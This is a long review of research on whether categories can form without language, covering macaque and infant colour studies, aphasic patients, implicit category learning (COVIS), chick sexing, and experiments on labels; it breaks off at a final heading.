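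The monkeys performed at chance when separating objects from Western and Eastern cultures, such as Easter eggs and mooncakes. They also did poorly at separating fire-related objects from water-related ones. People were almost perfect on both tasks. Wang suggests that these results mark the boundary between what vision alone can categorise and what requires cultural knowledge. But the monkeys had grown up in a laboratory, so their lack of experience with the objects may explain the results as much as their lack of words for them.

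Across all the rules, the monkeys' performance was most like that of networks trained on images alone, while people's was most like that of networks trained to match images with text. This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effects of language, because most of the image-only networks had learned to assign labels that people had chosen, so human words had already shaped their categories.

### Do monkeys have colour categories?

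Zhang and colleagues chose the rules and rewarded the monkeys for following them. Researchers can use colour to test whether animals also have categories that nobody taught them. Hues form a continuous circle, which English speakers divide into red, orange, yellow and so on, and macaques have nearly the same colour vision as people.

Early experiments suggested that many animals also divide the colour circle into categories. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) describes one in which pigeons learned to match colours to one of three samples and then had to match new colours. The hues at which they switched from one sample to another stayed much the same when the experimenters repeated the study with different training colours. An early macaque study also found categories like those of human adults, but according to *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024),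 that study had made colours from different categories easier to compare than colours from the same category. A later study found a boundary between blue and green in people but not in baboons.

Garside and colleagues tested four macaques with 64 colours spanning the whole colour circle. They used CIELUV, a standard colour system in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences. A monkey saw a coloured disc for three-quarters of a second, waited briefly, and then chose among four discs by looking at one. One disc always matched exactly, and only choosing that disc earned a reward, because rewarding near misses might have taught the animals a category. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

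The researchers looked for categories in the monkeys' mistakes. If a monkey has a category centred on orange, it should tend to remember a yellowish orange as closer to the centre than it was. Averaged over the four animals, the mistakes did lean towards two colours, a peach and a teal. However, mistakes can lean towards a colour because the colour system, CIELUV, is uneven. If the teals look more alike than CIELUV implies, monkeys will confuse them more often, even without a category.

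The two explanations make different predictions about neighbouring colours. Let p(B | A) be the probability that a monkey chooses B after seeing A, when both are available, and suppose that B is closer to the centre of a category. Then:

- if the category causes the mistakes, p(B | A) is greater than p(A | B);
- if uneven spacing causes them, p(B | A) and p(A | B) are equal.

Garside and colleagues fitted a model of each kind, together with a simpler model that had neither categories nor uneven spacing. They also reanalysed human data from earlier experiments. The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a row.

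| Data | Neither | Categories | Uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four macaques together | 199,397 | 198,005 | 196,792 |
| The macaque CA alone | 97,181 | 96,352 | 95,242 |
| People in one earlier experiment | 76,563 | 74,864 | 75,585 |

Uneven spacing best explains the mistakes of the macaques as a group, so Garside and colleagues conclude that the monkeys share no colour categories. The model with categories better explains people's mistakes, although the researchers think uneven spacing also contributes.

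One monkey, CA, also had a bias towards pea green, and there the confusions ran more in one direction than the other, as expected if CA had a category there. Garside and colleagues call this a private colour category. If the category is real, it shows that an animal can form a colour category without language, and that their method would have detected shared categories if there had been any. But uneven spacing is the best single model of CA's mistakes overall, so the evidence for the category comes from one region of the circle in one animal.

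The comparison with people is not exact. In the earlier experiments, people chose from a continuous ring of colours and got no rewards. Garside and colleagues also gave people the four-choice task online and found a similar pattern, but they had too little data per person to fit the models individually.

They suggest that language could bring people's categories into agreement. But people who share a language usually also live among similar coloured things, and so may learn to care about the same colours. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026), in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, tested whether such experience could be enough. Over nine years, they taught two monkeys the colours of twelve flat shapes, using six hues at two levels of brightness. In a matching task like Garside's, the trained monkeys each showed four to six biases, while untrained monkeys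 showed only two.

This suggests that using colours for years can create categories without words. But when Feibes and colleagues tried to distinguish categories from uneven spacing, as Garside and colleagues had done, the results were inconclusive. The biases were also in somewhat different places in the two animals, although both had learned the same shapes, so if the biases are categories, years of shared experience did not make them identical.

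### Infants who know no colour words

Human infants seem to agree more than the macaques do. In *Biological origins of color categorization* (2017), Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues tested infants aged four to six months. There were 179 of them, according to Live Science's *Babies Can Sort Colors Before They Learn the Words for Them*. Each infant saw one hue over eight trials and then a new one. Infants tend to look longer at something they find new, so if they can tell two hues apart but do not look longer at the second, they are treating the two as alike.

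By this measure, the infants divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, matching common divisions in the colour vocabularies of 110 languages. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) found that areas towards the back and sides of the brain in infants of five to seven months responded more when a display alternated between green and blue than when it alternated between two greens.

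These results are hard to reconcile with Garside's, since infants have no colour words and macaques have eyes similar to ours. Garside and colleagues point out that infants this young have already been exposed to human culture for months. This exposure could matter if adults surround them with toys and clothes in certain colours, but nobody has shown that it produces the five categories.

Another possibility is that the infants' divisions and the macaques' biases partly have the same source. Skelton and colleagues found that the infants' boundaries lined up with the axes along which the eye first encodes colour. The macaques' mistakes were biased away from the two ends of one of these axes. Garside and colleagues attribute this bias to uneven spacing between hues, which might also explain some of the infants' boundaries. Skelton and colleagues found that the distance between two hues in another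 standard colour system did not predict the infants' looking. But if distances in the standard systems are inaccurate, as Garside and colleagues argue, this result does not rule out uneven spacing.

The infants' agreement also results partly from the study's design. According to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which reanalysed the data, a separate group of infants saw each of the 13 pairs of hues. The five categories therefore come from the infants' combined results, and no single infant has shown all five.

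### People who have lost colour names

A patient known as LEW lost the names of colours after a stroke. Roberson, Davidoff and Braisby (1999), in *Similarity and categorisation*, asked him to sort colour chips into groups. He slowly succeeded with a small set of clearly different colours, but failed with a set of 58 chips despite several attempts.

Roberson and Davidoff, in *Language Loss and the Categorical Judgments of Colour*, describe LEW's method. He picked a chip, found the one most like it, then found the one most like the second, and so on. Each step was small, but enough of them lead from blue into purple. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet eventually no heap is left. A word such as "blue" might have helped LEW by giving him a fixed standard to compare every chip with, instead of the chip before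 it.

Roberson and colleagues nevertheless thought LEW still had colour categories but could not use them explicitly, because he chose by category when asked to pick the odd one out of three colours. But Haslam, Wills and colleagues (2007), in *Does maintenance of colour categories rely on language?*, found that in 13 of the 16 sets of three, the colour from the other category also looked the most different, so LEW could have chosen it without using categories.

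A second patient, RDS, had trouble naming colours after a stroke but could still name black, white and grey fairly well. *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* (Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues, 2019) reports that he named 34% of other colours correctly, compared with 93% for healthy people of similar age. He often worked out the name from an object, saying for instance that a patch was the colour of blood, so it must be red.

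The researchers then showed RDS two discs, each made of two colours, and asked which disc had two colours of the same category. One disc might have two blues and the other a brown and a red. He was right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the healthy group. When he had to choose the disc that matched a spoken colour name, he scored 76%, compared with 99% for the healthy group. His success in matching a name to a pair of discs did not predict his success in categorising the same pair, so it is unlikely that he was using the colour names he still knew to categorise.

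The difference between LEW and RDS may be due to the tasks. RDS had to compare two pairs of colours at a time, while LEW had to keep many chips in order and decide for himself how many groups to make. A name may help more with the second task than with the first. Roberson and Davidoff thought that LEW's lack of names was a serious handicap mainly when there were many colours to choose from.

A third patient makes this explanation less convincing. Haslam and colleagues followed JB, who had semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose the meanings of words. Over 15 months his colour naming fell from 70% to zero, and he could point to only 20% of the colours when he heard their names. He still sorted 60 chips without hesitation, and his groups matched those of healthy older adults as closely in the last session as in the first (0.75 and 0.74, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete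 agreement).

Perhaps LEW's stroke had damaged something else that sorting requires. Little is known about where his injury was. RDS's stroke had destroyed colour areas on the left side of the brain and weakened the connection between those on the right and areas involved in language. The colour areas on the right still responded and may have been enough for him to categorise colours.

LEW may also have been less unusual than he seemed. Roberson and colleagues compared his sorting with that of only three healthy people, who all made eight groups. Haslam and colleagues tested 27 healthy people and found much more variety. LEW's agreement with them was 0.67, about one standard deviation below their average agreement with one another.

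The cases of RDS and JB are good evidence that people can keep colour categories without being able to name them. They don't show whether people could have acquired the same categories without names, because both men learned their colours as speakers of a language.

### Categories that cannot be seen

If infants can distinguish people who are mistaken from people who are not, they have a much more abstract category than any in the experiments so far, because a false belief, unlike a colour or an animal, cannot be seen.

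In a 2005 experiment, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-old infants an actor who left a toy in one place. The toy moved while she was away. According to *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, infants looked longer when she searched in the toy's new place than when she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon took the longer looking as surprise and concluded that the infants expected her to act on her false belief. Others have proposed that infants predict her actions using something simpler than an understanding of belief.

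A related method records where children look *before* a person acts, to find out what they expect, but later results have been discouraging. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated one such experiment with 160 two-year-olds. Only about half looked towards where the person was about to act, so the experiment was a poor test of what the children thought she believed.

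*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study run across many laboratories, tested whether people look in different places depending on whether someone else knows where an object is. The 703 adults did, but where the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted. In pilot studies, toddlers had correctly anticipated actions from a person's goal, so they could at least follow what was happening.

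This experiment compared knowledge with ignorance and measured anticipation, whereas Onishi and Baillargeon's compared true with false belief and measured surprise. Still, a child who understands false beliefs at 15 months should be able to distinguish knowledge from ignorance a few months later, unless something about the task interferes, a possibility that Schuwerk and colleagues leave open.

*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports that children of 27 months respond differently to "know" and "think", well before they can explain the difference. But by that age they have heard a lot of talk about minds, which may contribute to an early sensitivity to beliefs. Infants' looking behaviour therefore supports Piccinini's implicit concepts less strongly than it seemed to in 2005.

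### Why individuals agree

Minds without words can form categories, at least when the members share enough visible features, but two such minds may not form the same ones. Zhang's monkeys all sorted by the same rules because those rules earned them juice. They also tended to find the same pictures difficult, with an average correlation of 0.49 between one monkey's accuracy and another's, and people tended to find those pictures hard too. Similar eyes and brains may explain much of this overlap in difficulty. Garside's monkeys also had similar eyes, but no reward favoured one way of grouping colours over another, and the only clear candidate for a category appeared in a single animal.

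Even people who share the same words can categorise differently. The 27 healthy people in Haslam's study all spoke English as their first language and named ten basic colours without a mistake. When they sorted the same 60 chips, one made three groups and another made 21.

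## Can people sort things by rules they cannot state?

Radiologists spend years learning to recognise tumours on X-rays, but even experts can only partly describe how they do it. Ashby and Valentin (2017), in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, give this as an example of a category that people learn without finding a rule they could put into words. Unlike monkeys and infants, radiologists have language, so a lack of words can't explain their difficulty. Perhaps people have two learning systems and can describe the results of only one. The best-known theory of this kind is COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), which F. Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998.

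According to COVIS, the *explicit* system tests rules a person could put into words. It keeps a rule such as "short lines go in A" in working memory and replaces it after too many wrong answers. The *procedural* system learns more slowly, by linking how a thing looks directly to a response. When a learner sees a line and presses the key for A, the brain connections active at that moment stay ready to change for a few seconds. If the learner finds out within that time that the answer was right, dopamine strengthens these connections, and the learner becomes more likely to press the same key for similar lines. The two systems compete to control the response, and the explicit system usually controls it at first.

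### Two ways to divide the same lines

Researchers test COVIS by comparing two kinds of task. For example, a learner might see lines one at a time and sort each into category A or B. Each line has a length *x*, in pixels, and an angle θ, in degrees from the horizontal.

- In a *rule-based* task, the boundary might be *x* = 150. Shorter lines belong in A and longer ones in B.
- In an *information-integration* task, the boundary might be θ = 0.36*x*. Lines steeper than this belong in A and flatter ones in B.

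In one of the experiments in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) used categories that the second boundary fits. They measured angles in units of 0.36 degrees, so the boundary is the diagonal *y* = *x* on their graph. The two boundaries classify four lines as follows.

| Length | Angle | 0.36 × length | Category by length alone | Category by the diagonal |
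|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 72° | 36° | A | A |
| 100 pixels | 18° | 36° | A | B |
| 200 pixels | 81° | 72° | B | A |
| 200 pixels | 36° | 72° | B | B |

The equation for the diagonal is short, but nobody can apply it by eye, because that would mean comparing a length with an angle. "Steep for its length" approximates the rule but doesn't specify how steep a line of a given length has to be. With the categories that Edmunds and colleagues used, someone who sorted by length alone would be right about three times in four.

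### Evidence for two systems

If the tasks depend on different systems, researchers should be able to disrupt learning in one task without disrupting it in the other, a result psychologists call a *dissociation*. *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003) compared immediate feedback with feedback 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds after the response. People learned almost nothing in the information-integration task when feedback was late, but even a 10-second delay did not impair rule-based learning. COVIS predicts this because a learner can remember a rule for 10 seconds, but late feedback can no longer change the connections in the procedural system.

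Having to keep something else in mind while learning has the opposite effect. People do worse at rule-based learning, but their information-integration learning hardly suffers. This is hard to explain if the information-integration task is simply harder. People do take longer to learn it, but if difficulty were the only difference, a distraction should affect it more.

Ashby and colleagues also found that swapping the two response keys after training impairs performance more in the information-integration task than in the rule-based one, which suggests that learners had linked the look of each line to a particular key. Pigeons learn both tasks at the same rate, while people learn the rule-based task faster. Ashby and Valentin conclude that neither task is harder in itself and that people learn the two in different ways. However, macaques and capuchin monkeys also learn the rule-based task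 faster. They have no words, so the advantage may come from the ability to attend to one property and ignore another. If so, the "verbal" system in COVIS may not depend on language.

The differences between the tasks also fade with practice. People who completed almost 14,000 trials became equally fast and accurate at both. Doing another task at the same time no longer interfered with either, and swapping the keys disrupted both equally. Someone who starts with a rule they can state may end up with much the same habit as someone who never had a rule.

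### One system or two?

Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2011), in *Systems of category learning*, question whether such results require more than one system. A dissociation can arise within a single system if people have learned one task better than the other. Suppose a disruption sets a learner back by the equivalent of 100 trials of practice. Accuracy may not visibly change on an easy task, where it levelled off long ago, but it may be ten percentage points lower on a harder task, where it is still rising with practice.

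Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, therefore used a stricter test called *state-trace analysis*. They plotted accuracy in one task against accuracy in the other, with a point for each condition of the experiment. If both depend on one underlying quantity, such as the amount learned, a condition that improves one cannot make the other worse, and all the points should lie on a single rising curve. If the points clearly depart from any such curve, at least two quantities are involved, though these need not belong to separate systems. When they applied the test to an experiment with swapped keys, the points were consistent with a single curve.

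The effect of delayed feedback passed the stricter test in Dunn and colleagues' first experiment, but in later ones it depended on what people saw while they waited. During the delay, people see a *mask*, a pattern meant to interfere with the lingering impression of the item. When Dunn and colleagues replaced the original mask with a fixed pattern that looked less like the items, the delay no longer harmed information-integration learning more than rule-based learning. COVIS's account of dopamine and timing implies that the choice of mask should not have mattered.

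In *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014) withheld feedback in a different way, giving people their results only after every six responses. This impaired information-integration learning but not learning of a one-dimensional rule. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019) objected that the information-integration task requires learners to use two properties, while the one-dimensional rule requires only one. They added a rule that uses both properties but is easy to state: short, upright lines belong in A and all others in B. Deferring feedback impaired learning of this rule as much as information-integration learning.

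However, Smith and colleagues had used rectangles filled with dots, which varied in size and density, while Le Pelley and colleagues had used lines. Edmunds and colleagues tried both. The table shows average accuracy in the last 100 of 600 trials, with ranges where they ran more than one experiment.

| Items and boundary | Immediate feedback | Feedback after every six trials |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, one property | 85% | 84% |
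| Dots, two properties, easy to state | 75–76% | 72% |
| Dots, diagonal | 82–84% | 70–71% |
| Lines, two properties, easy to state | 82% | 74% |

In a direct comparison using lines, deferring feedback harmed the diagonal task no more than the two-property rule. So both earlier results held up, but Le Pelley and colleagues' explanation did not apply to the dots. One possible reason is that density is hard to judge, so people used one property when they needed two, but they should then have done the same in the diagonal task, and it is unclear why deferred feedback harmed that task so much more with dots. COVIS doesn't explain the difference between dots and lines either.

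These averages leave out people who failed to learn, including 11 of the 20 who had the diagonal boundary and deferred feedback in one experiment with dots. A repeat of that experiment excluded only three of 24 and gave nearly the same result, so exclusions are unlikely to explain the finding. A bigger problem is that learners with deferred feedback heard a high tone for each correct answer and then a low tone for each error, so they knew how many of the six answers they had got right but not which ones. That count is enough to show whether a simple rule is working, but it is much less useful for learning where a particular kind of line belongs. Some of the dissociation may come from this missing information rather than the delay.

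Later evidence on the effect of a second task is also mixed. *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* (2025) reports that doing a second task at the same time impaired both kinds of learning when people categorised sounds, and that most people used rules in both.

Ashby (2026), in *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, still argues for two systems, because no single-system theory accounts for all the dissociations together. But he now thinks that people are more attached to explicit rules than COVIS assumed and switch systems less often. When two categories overlapped heavily, for instance, about 70% of learners kept to a one-dimensional rule, although the best such rule was right only 56% of the time, compared with 69% for the best procedural strategy. Only ten people took part, though experiments with less overlap showed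 a similar tendency. In Ashby's simulations, the models that best matched human behaviour switched only when the rule was doing badly and the procedural system was already doing fairly well.

Part of the disagreement is about how to tell which strategy a person used. Ashby plots a person's responses on a graph of the two properties and fits lines that divide the categories. He infers a rule if a vertical or horizontal line fits best, and procedural learning if a slanted line does. Edmunds and colleagues avoided this kind of analysis because earlier work had shown that it often misclassifies people's strategies. Even studies that use it don't always find the expected strategies. *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2023) reports that learners mainly used rule-like strategies in both kinds of task.

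### What a failure to report shows

Someone who sorts lines well but can't state the boundary may still be using a conscious rule. Edmunds and colleagues drew their lines from four clusters, so a three-part rule works well: short lines go in A, long lines go in B, and medium lines go in A only if they are steep. This rule would be right about 90% of the time, and people in their direct comparison averaged 82% with immediate feedback. Someone using it might be unable to describe the diagonal, and a researcher might then conclude that they had learned the diagonal unconsciously.

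*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets out two conditions that a test of unconscious learning must meet.

- The *Information Criterion* requires the test to ask about the information that actually improved performance.
- The *Sensitivity Criterion* requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge that a person has.

They apply both to an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987), in which people pressed keys to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. The target appeared seven times in a row, and its positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials together determined its position on the seventh. People became faster on the seventh trial, but none could describe the rule or even say which four trials mattered.

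But participants could have become faster without learning the whole rule. For example, if the target was in quarter A on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on the seventh as in B or C. Someone who had noticed this pattern could respond faster and could perhaps have described it. The researchers would not have counted that description as a correct report, so their test failed the Information Criterion.

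Shanks and St. John think it also failed the Sensitivity Criterion. People learned by pressing keys quickly while watching a screen and then had to describe the rule without those cues. They might have remembered more with the screen in front of them, just as some typists can recall where a letter is on the keyboard only by moving their fingers. A fairer test would repeat the learning conditions as closely as possible and change only the instructions, for instance by asking people to predict the next position.

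The opposite problem is that people may pass a test like this by following a hunch. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* (2022) discusses a visual search task in which a distracting item appears in one place more often than elsewhere. People get better at ignoring it there, and when asked, they identify that place more often than they would by chance. They might be guessing from unconscious knowledge, but researchers who say this cannot also treat failure on the same test as evidence of unconscious learning, because then no result could count against their view.

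Statistical tests can also miss awareness. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* (2026) used simulations to show that common tests often classify a whole group as unaware when some of its members are aware. Those members could be responsible for an effect that researchers then describe as unconscious. The paper is about awareness of things people see rather than of rules.

Shanks and St. John concluded in 1994 that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. They distinguished learning rules from memorising examples, and suggested that people often cannot state the rule in an experiment because they never learned one. In their account, people instead remember examples, or parts of examples, and judge new cases by their similarity to these. If so, someone who sorts well may have a latent concept without having learned a rule, even unconsciously.

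### Sexing day-old chicks

*Asking the right questions* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment in which telling people a rule they couldn't state helped them with rule-based categories but not with information-integration ones. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know which kind of category they are dealing with, and they seem to have guessed wrong about chick sexing, a well-known case.

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks soon after hatching, because males eat food but lay no eggs. The two look alike from the outside until they are about a month old. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent with gentle pressure and looks at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Sexers can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get over 98% right, looking at each for about half a second.

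*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert chicken sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide, and say they simply see that a chick is male or female. One sexer in the paper recalls a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*).

The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to see the difference between male and female chicks in a set of published pictures. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Margaret Shiffrar then observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked Carlson to circle the important region in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male's bead bulged outwards, while the female's was flat or hollow. Carlson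 agreed when they showed him a sketch, and some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

Biederman and Shiffrar tested this difference on students and academics who had never sexed a chick. These novices judged 18 pictures, half of them male, and got 60.5% right. Some then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shapes to look for. When they judged the same pictures again in a new order, they got 84% right. People who repeated the test without the sheet fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals got 72% right.

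The sheet also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. The correlation between their accuracy on each picture and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before they read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the shape of the bead explains much of how the professionals judged these pictures. The rise in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because the novices could have improved by using some other cue.

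But a minute of reading did not make the novices experts. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live chicks, whose beads they could squeeze to see the shape better. All five professionals misjudged one female whose hollow bead seemed to bulge in the photograph. The novices also knew that half the chicks were male, and they did not have to handle any birds.

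The experiment also does not show that experts consciously apply the rule about shape. The professionals said that they looked at the bead, but also that they matched each chick to one of many "types". They estimated that it took them about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and then years to learn the rarest types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that experts remember individual types for cases where the usual difference in shape is hard to see. If so, the rule describes most of what an expert can do, and memory for examples explains the remainder.

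None of the sexers recalled seeing simple diagrams like those on the sheet during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks and having experts check their decisions. Much of the skill's reputation for being beyond words seems to have arisen because nobody had described the main difference to beginners. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach an unstated skill, but success may depend on there being a simple visible difference to find.

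### How children make their skills explicit

Carlson needed outsiders to describe what he saw, but the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that children do something like this for themselves. She called the process *representational redescription*: a child who can already do something represents it again, in a form that other parts of the mind can use. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994), a summary of her 1992 book, presents this four-level theory as a way to combine Jerry Fodor's claim that much of the mind's structure is innate with Jean Piaget's claim that children build up their own knowledge.

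1. **Implicit (I).** The child has a procedure that works, but it runs as a whole. The child cannot take out one part of it and use that part for something else.
2. **Explicit 1 (E1).** The child has a simpler description of the procedure, with parts that can change and connect to other knowledge. The child is not conscious of this description.
3. **Explicit 2 (E2).** The child can become conscious of the knowledge but cannot yet put it into words.
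4. **Explicit 3 (E3).** The child can state it.

A distinction at E1 or E2 is still latent, because the child cannot state it, but the child can do more with it than they could at level I. The levels apply to each skill separately, so a child may have reached E3 in one skill and still be at level I in another.

Karmiloff-Smith thought that redescription often begins after a child has mastered a skill, and can make performance worse for a while. She and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of about four balanced most of the blocks by feel. Children of about six placed every block at its middle, and when the weighted ones fell off, they often concluded that those blocks could not balance. By about eight, children could balance both kinds again and took the weight into account. The six-year-olds acted on a general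 idea that things balance in the middle, whether or not they could state it.

In 1990, Karmiloff-Smith used drawings to study the same kind of change. She asked children aged roughly four to eleven to draw a house and then "a house that does not exist", then repeated the task with a man and an animal. The younger children mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left something out. Older children also moved parts around or added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. This resembles the recombination that Gareth Evans required of thoughts, though the children were recombining parts of drawings.

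Karmiloff-Smith thought the younger children had a fixed drawing routine, and that they could leave off the last step but could not easily interrupt the routine to insert something new. They might also not have thought of anything more unusual, so she asked some five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads. Several drew two heads and then went on to give each head its own body, arms and legs.

These children may just have misunderstood an odd request. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997) reported that young children did better at drawing a two-headed man when they had seen an example. If a picture alone helps, the drawing routine cannot be as rigid as the original results suggested. The drawings would then be weaker evidence for the general theory, though it could still be right, since it doesn't require every early skill to run in a fixed order.

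In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that simple neural networks lack this process. One of their examples was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds. Its designers found that its internal activity separated vowels from consonants, but nothing in the network could use that distinction for another purpose, such as counting the vowels in a word. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith described such knowledge as being *in* the system without being available *to* the system. NETtalk would have needed new training for any new task, while a child who has mastered a skill may reorganise it without further examples.

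The argument is about what these networks did with their knowledge, so it doesn't rule out a network that could do more. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith discussed what else a network would need, and some language models can now describe habits they acquired in training. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, praised their paper and suggested that words might help bring about redescription. A child may repeat "hot" near a stove before properly understanding the word, and so acquire a label to which later knowledge can attach.

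### When putting something into words does harm

If people learn some categories best without a rule, looking for one could slow them down. Ashby and Valentin cite a study in which people with less working memory capacity learned information-integration categories better than people with more, perhaps because they gave up on rules sooner. Supporters of COVIS also expected people to learn these categories less well when told the correct one after each mistake, since this would encourage them to keep testing rules. But Dunn and colleagues found that this fuller feedback did not affect rule-based and information-integration tasks differently.

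There is better evidence that describing something can make it harder to recognise. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery and later asked some of them to describe the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated task. Those who had described the face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a lineup. The researchers called this *verbal overshadowing*.

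In 2014, Alogna and colleagues published two large sets of replications, in which many laboratories followed the same plan. People who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him, but the difference was 16 points when they waited 20 minutes before describing him. So the effect is real, but it is smaller than in the original experiment and depends heavily on timing.

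It is less clear that describing the robber damages the memory of his face. Mickes and Wixted (2015) pointed out that the lineups always included the robber. People who have struggled to describe a face may become more reluctant to choose anyone. That would lower their score in these lineups, but it would protect an innocent suspect in a lineup without the robber. To separate the two explanations, researchers also need to know how often people choose someone when the robber is absent.

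The effect concerns recognising one person, so it may not apply to sorting things into categories. Whether a description helps also depends on whether it identifies a distinguishing feature. The sheet for novice chick sexers described the one difference that mattered, but a witness's description of a young man with short dark hair may fit everyone in the lineup.

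## What does a word add for a single learner?

The sheet for novice chick sexers helped because it described where to look and what shapes to look for. A name such as "cockerel" doesn't describe either, but in some experiments people learn categories faster when each has a name, even if someone already corrects their every mistake. This suggests that a word can do more than refer to a category the learner has already formed.

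### Names for two kinds of alien

In *Language is not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) asked students to imagine exploring a planet where they had to approach some aliens and avoid others. Half of the 16 aliens had flatter bases and a subtle ridge on the head, and the other half had rounder bases and smoother heads. On each trial, an alien appeared, followed by a small explorer above, below or beside it. The student pressed a key to move the explorer towards or away from the alien, then heard a bell if the answer was right or a buzz if it was wrong.

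Some students then also saw a nonsense word, "leebish" or "grecious", next to the alien. The word appeared after they had answered, and it was redundant because they could already tell from the bell or buzz which kind of alien it was. Both groups did nine blocks of 16 trials and saw the aliens for the same length of time.

Students with labels learned the categories faster and were more accurate in the early blocks. However, the experimenters had told the label group to pay careful attention to the names and said that earlier visitors had found them useful. This may have led those students to study the aliens more closely.

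A second experiment, with 75 students, tested whether any extra cue would help. Some students saw written labels, some heard spoken ones and some had no labels. A fourth group learned that the two kinds of alien lived on different sides of the planet, and after each answer the alien moved up or down to show where it lived. Students with either kind of label learned faster, but the movement gave no benefit, even though it carried the same information as a name. Lupyan and colleagues concluded that labels help in a way that a nonverbal association does not. But location may be an unusually poor cue, since people expect things with different names to differ in kind and have less reason to expect this of things that live in different places.

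### Repeating the experiment

*Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) reports an online repeat of the second experiment, in which people with labels did not learn the categories faster. A course write-up of what appears to be the same experiment, *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'* (Kaicher, 2025), lists 76 participants aged 22 to 78, with 19 in each group. People with spoken labels scored an average of 4.6 percentage points higher than people with no labels, while those with the location cue scored 2.2 points lower and those with written labels scored 3.9 points lower.

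The write-up reports a significant difference between spoken and written labels, but its analysis treats the 684 block scores, nine from each of 76 participants, as if each came from a different person. A few quick learners who happened to be in the spoken-label group could therefore have produced the difference.

The same mistake has the opposite effect on the main question, whether the groups improved at different rates. Some people do better than others throughout, and an analysis that ignores who produced each score counts these lasting differences as noise, which can hide a real difference in the rate of learning. A negative result from this experiment is convincing only if the analysis links each person's nine scores.

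Participants in the replication were also less accurate overall than the original students. Kaicher suggests that the benefit of labels may not be robust and may depend on small details of the task.

Mertens, Colunga and Kim (2025) had more success with a different set of aliens in *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*. The aliens had identical bodies but differed in their single eye, a patch of stripes that varied in tilt and spacing. The stripes were roughly vertical for friendly aliens and roughly horizontal for hostile ones. The analysis included 41 students, about half of whom heard the name "gowachi" or "havnori" after each answer.

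Accuracy rose faster with names, but the groups did not differ significantly in any of the six blocks, and the label group was slightly behind in the third. This is evidence that the two learning curves had different shapes, but it does not show that students with names clearly knew the categories better at any particular stage.

*Labels aid in the more difficult of two category learning tasks* (Mertens and Colunga, 2024) tested categories based on tilt and on spacing with 96 students, and labels helped only with tilt. Mertens and colleagues therefore used only tilt categories in their later experiment. This makes it a fair test of whether the earlier finding holds up, but it can't show that labels help in general.

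The earlier experiment also excluded 35 students who were not reliably better than chance by the end, including half of those learning to sort by tilt. If labels affect whether someone learns the categories at all, leaving out those who failed could distort the comparison. A more lenient rule, which excluded 16 students, gave the same pattern of results.

### When names slow learning down

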